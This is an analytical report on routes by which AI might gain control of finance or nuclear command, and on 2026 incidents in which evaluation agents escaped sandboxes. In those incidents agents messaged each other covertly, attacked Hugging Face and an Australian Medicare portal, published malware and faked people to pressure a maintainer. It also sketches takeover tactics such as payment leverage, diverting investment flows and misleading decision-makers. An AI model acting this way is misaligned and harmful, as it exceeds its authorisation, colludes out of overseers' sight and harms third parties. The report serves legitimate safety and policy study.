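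The IMF says that the most capable hacking models are not yet widely available, and that specialised financial software is harder to attack than open-source software, whose code anyone can read. It expects both protections to weaken quickly. AI also helps defenders find faults before attackers do, and OpenAI has given selected defenders a special version of GPT-5.5 for this purpose. But a fuller study published the next month, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), warns that attack and defence at machine speed could outpace any human response. Spain's central bank thinks institutions may have to reconsider at least part of their existing defences (Banco de España, *Financial Stability Implications of Technological Disruption in Cyber Security*, 2026).

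These are warnings about what could happen. The World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (2024) quotes the IMF's earlier finding that no cyber incident had yet threatened the financial system as a whole. The Atlantic Council's *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems* claims that in March 2025 several Western institutions detected signs of attackers feeding false data to their trading models. It gives no source and says the details are confidential, so the claim deserves little weight.

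Disabling a payment system would be sabotage, and it would give an AI control only if the AI could use the threat of disruption as leverage. The AI would have to convince people that it could restore the system and would do so if they gave in. It would also harm itself by disabling payments if it needed to buy electricity and chips. Backups that the AI could not reach would remove most of its leverage. The IMF recommends that institutions prepare to limit the spread of an attack and recover quickly, since some attacks will succeed.

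### Becoming indispensable

An AI could gain influence over markets without attacking anyone, if institutions came to rely on its advice. It would have to be about as good as its human competitors and cheaper, for long enough that banks and pension funds stopped employing people who could do the work. This gradual handover would probably take years.

Davey reported in 2017 that programs handled over half of the trading volume in American shares. In the Tokyo data, fast traders usually accounted for 50–60% of the volume of orders for immediate execution. Most trading programs do one narrow job, such as quoting prices or splitting up a large order.

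People have also begun to give language models money to trade. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded their users' own cryptocurrency for 21 days, in a market of 12 "memecoins", or joke currencies. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) describes Alpha Arena, a contest that gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures without human help. Two made a profit in the first season and four lost money.

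Other tests have also had mixed results. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), some agents made money in live markets, including one that earned 8.61% on Tesla shares, but the results varied greatly with the agent's design and the asset it traded. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that models people rate highly as chatbots are not necessarily better traders. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models simulated money to trade American shares every hour, and concluded that being able to explain finance doesn't make a model good at trading.

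The most careful comparison is *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026). Beta is the part of a return that comes from the market's own movement, and alpha is what the trader adds. In replays of past markets, a simple trend-following rule made more than any of the six models. The models chose the right kind of news but acted on it too late to profit, and they earned as much without the headlines. All six lost less than an index fund in 2022, but only because they held fewer shares. The researchers ran three of the models only once per period, and none had private information or specialised training, so a better-equipped agent might do better.

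Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside the Trading Loop* that their trading system gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, compared with 14.4% for an S&P 500 fund. The account used simulated money and ran on fixed backup rules instead of the language models' advice, and its largest fall was bigger than the fund's. The gain is therefore hardly evidence that language models can trade.

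All this makes it unlikely that today's general-purpose models could trade their way to great wealth. It is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, or about the private systems of hedge funds, which don't publish their methods. An AI also doesn't have to beat the market to become indispensable. Clients keep paying human fund managers even though most of them fail to beat the market over long periods.

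An AI that advised on $10 trillion of investments could divert 0.1%, or $10 billion, a year to companies it favoured. Clients would hardly notice, because prices often move much more than that in a single day. Institutions could protect themselves by using several unrelated advisers and keeping enough skilled staff to check them. But competition would discourage them from paying for this, so regulators would probably have to require it.

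### Who can close the market

The main objection to the fear that an AI would take over finance is that ownership depends on states to enforce it. A share is an entry in a register, and it has value only because courts will uphold the owner's rights. Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia did not get the money back, even though it had nuclear weapons. Governments could freeze an AI's shares and bank deposits in the same way.

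Authorities can also close markets or cancel trades. The New York Stock Exchange stopped trading shares for more than four months in 1914. In March 2022 the London Metal Exchange suspended nickel trading after the price more than doubled within hours, and cancelled about $12 billion of trades. Two American investment firms sued the exchange and lost.

This is a strong objection to the idea that an AI could seize the financial system just by becoming rich. It applies less to wealth the AI has already spent on things such as data centres and robots, because changing a register doesn't switch them off. It is also weaker for cryptocurrency, where a secret key is usually enough to move the money. The Atlantic Council notes that hackers linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025, the largest part of the over $2 billion they took that year. Thieves still have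 to find people who will accept the coins, and governments can punish those people, but North Korea has evidently found enough who will.

Those who fear an AI takeover can reply that the power to close a market helps only if people notice the problem, agree on what to do and accept the consequences. People often notice late. Knight's computers sent its staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before trading began, but nobody acted on them. After the flash crash, American prosecutors took almost five years to charge Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with spoofing in the E-mini market that day. Wellman told Davey that regulators were "really outgunned" in technology. An AI that spread its holdings among hundreds of companies would be much harder to detect than Knight's fault or Sarao's trading.

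Countries may also find it hard to agree. If the AI's companies employed many people and paid a lot of tax in one country, that country might refuse to join the others in freezing the companies' assets.

The harm from a shutdown depends on what people close and for how long. Nasdaq stopped trading for about three hours in August 2013 because of a computer fault, and its main index rose slightly when trading resumed. A closure of several weeks would be much worse for companies that need to raise money and for anyone who has to sell investments to pay a debt. Stopping payments would hurt almost everyone within days, since employers could not pay wages and shops could not pay their suppliers.

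The reply is therefore weak if an AI suddenly crashes prices or takes a visible fortune, because a sudden loss attracts attention and gives people a reason to accept a closure. It is much stronger if every large bank has used the AI for ten years, because, as in any gradual handover, an order to stop using it might cause the crisis that the order was meant to prevent.

A state's power over property also depends on police and soldiers who obey it. A court order would be much harder to enforce against an AI that controlled weapons as well as wealth.

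## How an AI might gain control of strategic defence, and what would stop it

Access to a missile would not be enough for an AI to control nuclear weapons, because a launch is the last of several steps. Sensors have to report an attack, officers have to judge whether the report is true, a leader has to decide on a response, and the order has to reach the crews in a form they can authenticate. An AI would have to take over several of these steps, or influence the people at one of them enough to set off the rest.

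### The chain from sensor to missile

The table follows American practice. Other nuclear states arrange things differently and keep more of the detail secret.

| Link | What machines do in late 2026 | What still requires people |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and warning | Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars then track the missiles | Checking that the equipment is working |
| Assessment | Software combines the readings and predicts where the missiles will land | Judging whether the attack is real |
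| Decision | Computers prepare information for the president | Choosing whether and how to respond |
| Authenticated orders | Networks encrypt and carry the message | Confirming the president's identity, issuing the order and checking its codes |
| Delivery | Missiles steer themselves once they have left | Launching them |

Participants in workshops held by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) broadly agreed that AI is already used in parts of nuclear command, mainly in early warning and signals processing. They were more concerned about results meant to support a rapid decision than about results that people have time to check. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* predicts that AI will play a larger part in supporting decisions over the next decade.

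Causing a nuclear war is much easier than controlling an arsenal. One convincing false warning might be enough to start a war, but it would not give the AI control of the remaining forces. For lasting control, the AI would have to command the weapons for months while people still guarded the bunkers and serviced the missiles. The fictional computer Colossus has such control only because a government gave it to the machine.

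### Breaking into the command network

An AI could try to break into the nuclear command network and send a launch order itself. AI agents have already broken into companies' computers, but nuclear command is a much harder target. Its most important networks are separate from the public internet, and crews check every order against codes they hold. In an American missile field, two officers must turn their keys together, and normally a second crew elsewhere must do the same. The codes are a stronger safeguard than the officers' judgment, because crews train to carry out a valid order promptly.

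The equipment's age has accidentally helped protect it. Until 2019, a network that carried American launch orders used eight-inch floppy disks. The replacement systems will have more software and more connections, which will give intruders more ways to get in.

Disrupting the chain takes less skill than forging an order, because almost any damage is enough. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy cyberattack had already compromised its forces. An AI that blinded a country's warning satellites would gain no weapons, but the government might mistake the failure for the start of an attack by another state.

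An AI that still needed power stations and chip factories run by people would have a strong reason to avoid nuclear war. It could gain more by threatening one, if people believed the threat and could not remove the warheads by hand. An AI therefore seems unlikely to seize an arsenal suddenly while people still do the physical work.

### Deceiving the people who decide

An AI wouldn't have to forge an order if it could mislead a leader into giving a real one. People involved in such decisions have received false information before, without anyone intending it.

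On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air-defence headquarters in Colorado and at the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had got into a live computer. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Officers then checked directly with the radar stations and the satellite system, which had detected no missiles, and the alert ended within minutes.

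On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American launch and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought the United States was unlikely to begin a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm. Petrov later said he had been far from certain. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm, so it is an exaggeration to say he alone prevented a war.

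In both cases people used knowledge that the warning system did not have. Such knowledge matters because the chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack already was. Suppose a system detects every real attack but also gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If a severe crisis raises that chance to one in 100, about 91% of alarms are real, although the screens look the same.

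The right response therefore depends heavily on how likely war was before the alarm, which satellites cannot measure. Petrov estimated it from what he knew of strategy. A machine could use such an estimate too, but someone would have to supply it or trust the machine to make its own. People can also get the estimate badly wrong. Relations between the superpowers were very tense in 1983, and a more fearful officer might have believed the alarm.

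To deceive officers deliberately, an AI would have to get past the kind of checks that exposed the false alarm in 1979. It would need satellites and radars to agree, and it would need to keep officers from reaching anyone who could contradict the sensors. Its task might be easier if the officers already relied on it. In 2018, experts convened by RAND, an American policy research institute, worried that commanders might launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that someone had fed false information, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018).

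People also tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, especially under stress. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) describes this tendency and warns that commanders may receive machine-generated lists of options that neglect more creative solutions. An AI that wrote such a list could influence a president without stating anything false, for instance by leaving out the option of calling the opposing government.

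### Delegating the decision to save time

A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in about ten minutes, a third of the time an intercontinental missile takes. In that time, a government has to detect the missile, assess the threat and transmit orders. A government that fears losing its weapons before it can use them has a reason to let machines do more of this work.

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike on Moscow would kill them before they could order retaliation, and in the mid-1980s the Soviet Union put a system called Perimeter into service. According to *The Dead Hand*, David Hoffman's 2009 history of the arms race, the Soviets considered a fully automatic version but rejected it. In the system they built, leaders would activate Perimeter during a crisis. If it then lost contact with them and its sensors detected nuclear explosions, authority would pass to a few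 officers in a deep bunker, who could launch rockets that broadcast the firing order to the remaining missiles.

Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system, Perimeter, as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and add that such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Perimeter is good evidence that a government will consider delegating launch decisions when it fears for its survival, but the Soviets also showed restraint by leaving the last decision to people. The system may even have reduced the pressure to act quickly, because a leader who doubted a warning could wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was true and he was killed.

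Submarines that nobody can find also reduce the pressure, because they can retaliate days after an attack. They might not do so if AI could find them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists a "transparent ocean" and the ability to locate mobile missile launchers among the breakthroughs that AI might bring. James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and would be hard for even a superintelligence to overcome. But Rendall and colleagues point out that states might be quick to fire in a crisis even if their fear of a first strike was mistaken.

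Delegation also imposes risks on people who had no say in it. Suppose a government accepts a launch system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing by mistake each year, because it thinks a surprise attack is more likely than that. If its rival makes the same choice, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one system will fire by mistake within 50 years.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave when they play or advise national leaders. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues ran war games in which language models, all now obsolete, led invented nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and that in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

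Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in a more elaborate game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, and the two didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, and their 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes the program imitated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that the choice had been replaced.

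The table shows how often each model reached each level. Tactical weapons are for the battlefield, while strategic weapons threaten the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times through simulated accidents, although the actions it had chosen were already extreme. Eight of the options involved some concession, from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any of them.

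GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. This is still the most troubling result for anyone considering delegation, because shortage of time is the main reason to delegate.

Jensen and colleagues used a much larger and simpler test. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, and the researchers varied the country and the wording. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

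Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. All five models agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% at least one model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same question. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often.

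On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. This gap may partly reflect the countries' actual policies. The language of the prompt can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

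GPT-5.2 took part in both of the larger studies, and used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, but even a 2% chance on each turn would give only a 28% chance over 16 turns, so the number of turns explains only part of the difference. The rest probably comes from the design of Payne's game, which had a winner and an opponent that also escalated.

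These studies are useful warnings about advice from language models, but they do not measure the risk of war because they leave out the officials who would receive the advice and could reject it. Jensen and colleagues also had no answers from human experts to compare with the models'. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US-China conflict game that had no nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Fixed options may also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time.

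The games also do not test whether an AI would try to seize weapons for itself, because the models were put in charge from the start and asked what to do.

### RAND on extinction and on stopping a rogue AI

In 2025 researchers at RAND asked whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate, and one of them explained the findings in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* An AI would have to aim at extinction, gain control of the necessary physical systems, get people to help it while hiding its purpose, and be able to survive without humans. Even if it fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive, because humans are so numerous and widespread.

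The Sociable reports the study's conclusion that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. It could still cause great devastation if people programmed it to do so and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. Even without causing extinction, a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, and an AI that wanted to rule would have no reason to kill everyone. A war that starts by mistake also does not require an AI to aim at disaster.

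A second RAND paper considered what governments could do about a rogue AI that had already spread across the world's computers. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three options:

- exploding nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics on the ground
- shutting down the global internet
- using specialised AI against the rogue one

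None of these is reliable, according to the summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). The internet has no central switch, and shutting it down would do devastating economic damage. A pulse might provoke nuclear retaliation. That danger is plausible because warning officers in other countries would see a missile rising and have only minutes to decide whether to believe the launching country's explanation.

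Governments would also need to know who was attacking them. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to establish who was responsible. A government that wrongly blamed a rival state might retaliate against another victim of the attack. Because there is no dependable remedy, it is much more important to keep AI out of the most dangerous links in the chain.

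### The rules on human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

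That statement covers only the decision. A state could let machines do all the assessment and show the president a single conclusion without breaking its promise. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022 to keep people involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" such decisions.

American law is narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers only what happens after the president makes a nuclear decision. The defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year makes it national policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out such decisions. In May 2026 the Trump administration said it would keep a human "in the loop" for informing the decisions as well.

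In Pentagon usage, a person is "in the loop" if the weapon can engage only the specific targets that an operator has selected and authorised. Somebody who can only interrupt an automatic attack is "on the loop". An officer with 30 seconds to approve a machine's recommendation would count as in the loop but have little chance to disagree. This is one reason Kimball calls the principle necessary but insufficient. A report by NTI (2025), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, raises the same concern. According to the Arms Control Association, as of July 2026 the major nuclear states had not agreed on definitions and were not discussing how to apply or enforce the principle.

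The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but a senior official can waive the requirement. In Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists says that the directive does not yet apply specifically to nuclear weapons, and that he knows of no standing Pentagon guidance on AI in nuclear command.

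The Pentagon has also tried to loosen limits that companies set. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, reports that Anthropic refused to remove safeguards that kept its model Claude from powering fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered Claude's removal from military systems. The dispute suggests that a military customer may regard human control as an obstacle, although it wasn't about nuclear launch.

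The United Nations General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI in 2024 and invited states to comment. Russia replied that it supported human control but opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define it. In late 2025 the Assembly passed another resolution, on AI in nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia voted against it, and neither resolution binds states.

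Kimball had urged Presidents Trump and Xi to use their summit in September 2026 to start talks on nuclear risks and on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. Afterwards the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. It could be very useful in a crisis like the one in RAND's exercise, because one government could tell the other that a runaway system was responsible. But a channel for reporting incidents is not an agreement on what AI may do in nuclear command.

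Kimball also proposes independent audits and automated "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading towards nuclear escalation. His most important proposal may be that states should stop planning for prompt retaliation, because doing so would remove much of the reason for handing decisions to machines.

### Whether rivalry will remove people from the chain

Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect states to compete for AI-enabled military dominance. They advise governments to adopt AI-enabled weapons and to integrate AI "carefully" into command and control, which they consider increasingly essential for military strength. But they also fear losing control of AI, and say technical fixes alone won't solve the problem of keeping such systems under human control. That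 they recommend military AI despite this fear is a sign of the pressure to compete.

They expect rivals to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks dominance, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Such threats might slow a race, but a strike on a data centre could start the crisis everyone hopes to avoid. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a historian's account of the race, Ferguson (2026) instead proposes arms control between the United States and China, modelled on Cold War détente.

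The political scientist Jon Lindsay doubts that military automation will go as far as its supporters hope or its critics fear. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, he argues that commercial AI succeeds because it has plentiful data, many chances to practise and a stable legal order, and that war offers much less of each. When armies automate, they usually need more people to maintain the systems and correct their errors.

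Lindsay's main example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for an automatic shield against missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could make the software trustworthy. Engineers could not test it under realistic conditions, and it would have to work the first time. Military programmers often repair software in the field, but they would have no chance to do so in a war that lasted 30 to 90 minutes.

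This is a strong argument that automated nuclear decisions would be unreliable, but a weaker one that governments won't automate them. Armies usually learn from failures in battle, but they have no nuclear war between two nuclear powers to learn from. A government that overestimated its software might discover the mistake only when the software fired. Lindsay's argument is more reassuring about an AI trying to run a war by itself, since it would also have poor information and untested plans.

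RAND researchers considered six ways in which AI might cause a major war and concluded that none was likely to do so directly. They expect deterrence and human oversight to remain in place, and crises to be managed as leaders usually have managed them. Their conclusion depends on that oversight remaining effective, which rivalry puts at risk.

Delegation under time pressure is the best supported of the three routes, though only in a partial form. States already use AI in early warning, rivalry gives them a reason to use more of it, and the Soviet Union once came close to removing people altogether. Most likely, people will keep the final decision but rely increasingly on assessments they have no time to check. That would also make deception easier, because anyone who misled the software could mislead the president. The case for direct intrusion is much weaker, because no AI has publicly shown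 the necessary skill against nuclear command networks, and people would still physically hold the weapons. Even partial delegation is more likely to lead to a mistaken war than to lasting rule by an AI.

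## Whether developers control the systems they have now

In 2026, AI agents that were being trained or tested broke into computer systems nobody had asked them to enter. The organisations running them usually found out days, weeks or months later. Several of these organisations have published detailed accounts, which are the best evidence so far of how much control developers have in practice.

### The attack on Hugging Face

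In July, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises, to measure how well its models could hack. In each exercise, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code, or flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet. It gave them fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see what they could do. Its models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and some exercises turned out to be impossible.

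Agents stuck on these exercises found a way to leave messages for one another, and then a way onto the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

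Most of the agents had already got the right flag by cheating. They expected the scoring program to check how they had found it as well, and were trying to learn from Hugging Face's data how the scoring worked. But OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. Agents began leaving messages for one another on 12 May, and later that month one of the company's teams saw some of this activity, as well as forbidden internet access. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents crashed the internal service they were using to communicate. Security staff did not grasp the significance of the crash. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again.

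Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a cluster of research computers. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the test runs. The next day, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they were already invalid.

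### Medicare, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

A few weeks earlier, on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine had hacked an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal had refused some of its requests, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent read some internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

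OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it took another four weeks to tell Australia, and then emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. They took the portal offline on 15 September. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told members of parliament that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the company's email.

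When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began to review 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Their task was to find a flag in a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the test environment. The earliest cases dated from April, and Anthropic found them only in late July. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

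The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had considered whether this would be a real attack, but convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

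The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

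In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. They found no harm, but concluded that in several cases the agents had come close to succeeding and only human vigilance had stopped them.

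### How long people took to notice

| Case | When the agents acted | When the organisation running them found out | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | 23–24 July | At least 12 weeks |
| AISI's tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | 3 days |

The delays were long mainly because hardly anyone was watching, not because the agents were especially good at hiding. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be too generous, because the company improved its monitors after studying this incident. Still, AISI's result suggests that people can act quickly once they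 are warned.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One of OpenAI's own teams had already seen the problem by May, so the company would have needed no new technology to find it then.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many such incidents there have been. In September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). OpenAI then adopted a disclosure framework and published six more incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A month later it published another four, including two that it rated critical but had not discovered or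 disclosed for months (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models search its records for more such activity. California sued the company on 16 November. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI had internally acknowledged at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits. OpenAI disputes the suit, and no court has tested the figure.

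### The pauses and how they ended

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's largest planned training runs stayed on hold after that, while smaller runs and tests continued. According to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, the largest run restarted on 28 August.

The company also now requires monitoring of the written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is an improvement on July, when the tests continued while staff were still working out what had gone wrong.

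The changes did not prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from their sealed-off environments and reached the live internet, and the company repaired the weaknesses they had used. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

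Training resumed without internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation has verified this.

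In September 2026 Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers may have waited only about a month longer than planned.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it first saw signs of the problem, and gave no date for resuming them in its July account. AISI stopped the related evaluations and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. It now requires testers to justify giving agents internet access, and it is introducing monitoring that can block forbidden actions during a test.

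These decisions count in favour of human control, since they were costly and voluntary. But OpenAI's two pauses were short, so they are weak evidence that a company would stop for a year while its rivals carried on.

### Two readings of the incidents

Stuart Russell, who takes the more alarming view, told a conference in India in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening and could easily happen in financial markets too, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. On this view, systems well short of superintelligence already act outside their limits for days before anyone notices, so people have little chance of controlling much cleverer ones.

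The agents' cooperation strongly supports this view. Holden Karnofsky had to assume that copies of an AI would work together against people, but in July hundreds of agents worked together without anyone telling them to. They shared out tasks and followed one another's instructions, and some ruined their own chances in the test to gather information for the rest. Of 533 agents already on the message board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, although Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical. This also makes it hard to accept Yann LeCun's claim that they did exactly what people had asked.

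Some evidence suggests that the problem grows with ability. OpenAI said in July that its earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, whereas a newer one often kept trying, including by looking for a way out of its sandbox. Anthropic's three cases suggest the opposite, because only its newest model stopped when it recognised that its target was real. The company warns against concluding much from so few cases. Persistence and good judgment may both be increasing. If so, the result will depend on which one developers' training rewards more.

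Ordinary precautions worked well when people used them. OpenAI found that the tendency to attack its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the usual ChatGPT instructions and software. Such a large effect would be hard to explain if the agents were already beyond human control. Some agents also refused to join the attack, and one took destructive action to stop others from copying private data.

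People can also blame AI for failures before there is evidence that it was responsible. In November the US homeland security secretary repeated a suggestion that superintelligence might have caused failures at several large organisations. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to ordinary faults, including a router installation and a software bug.

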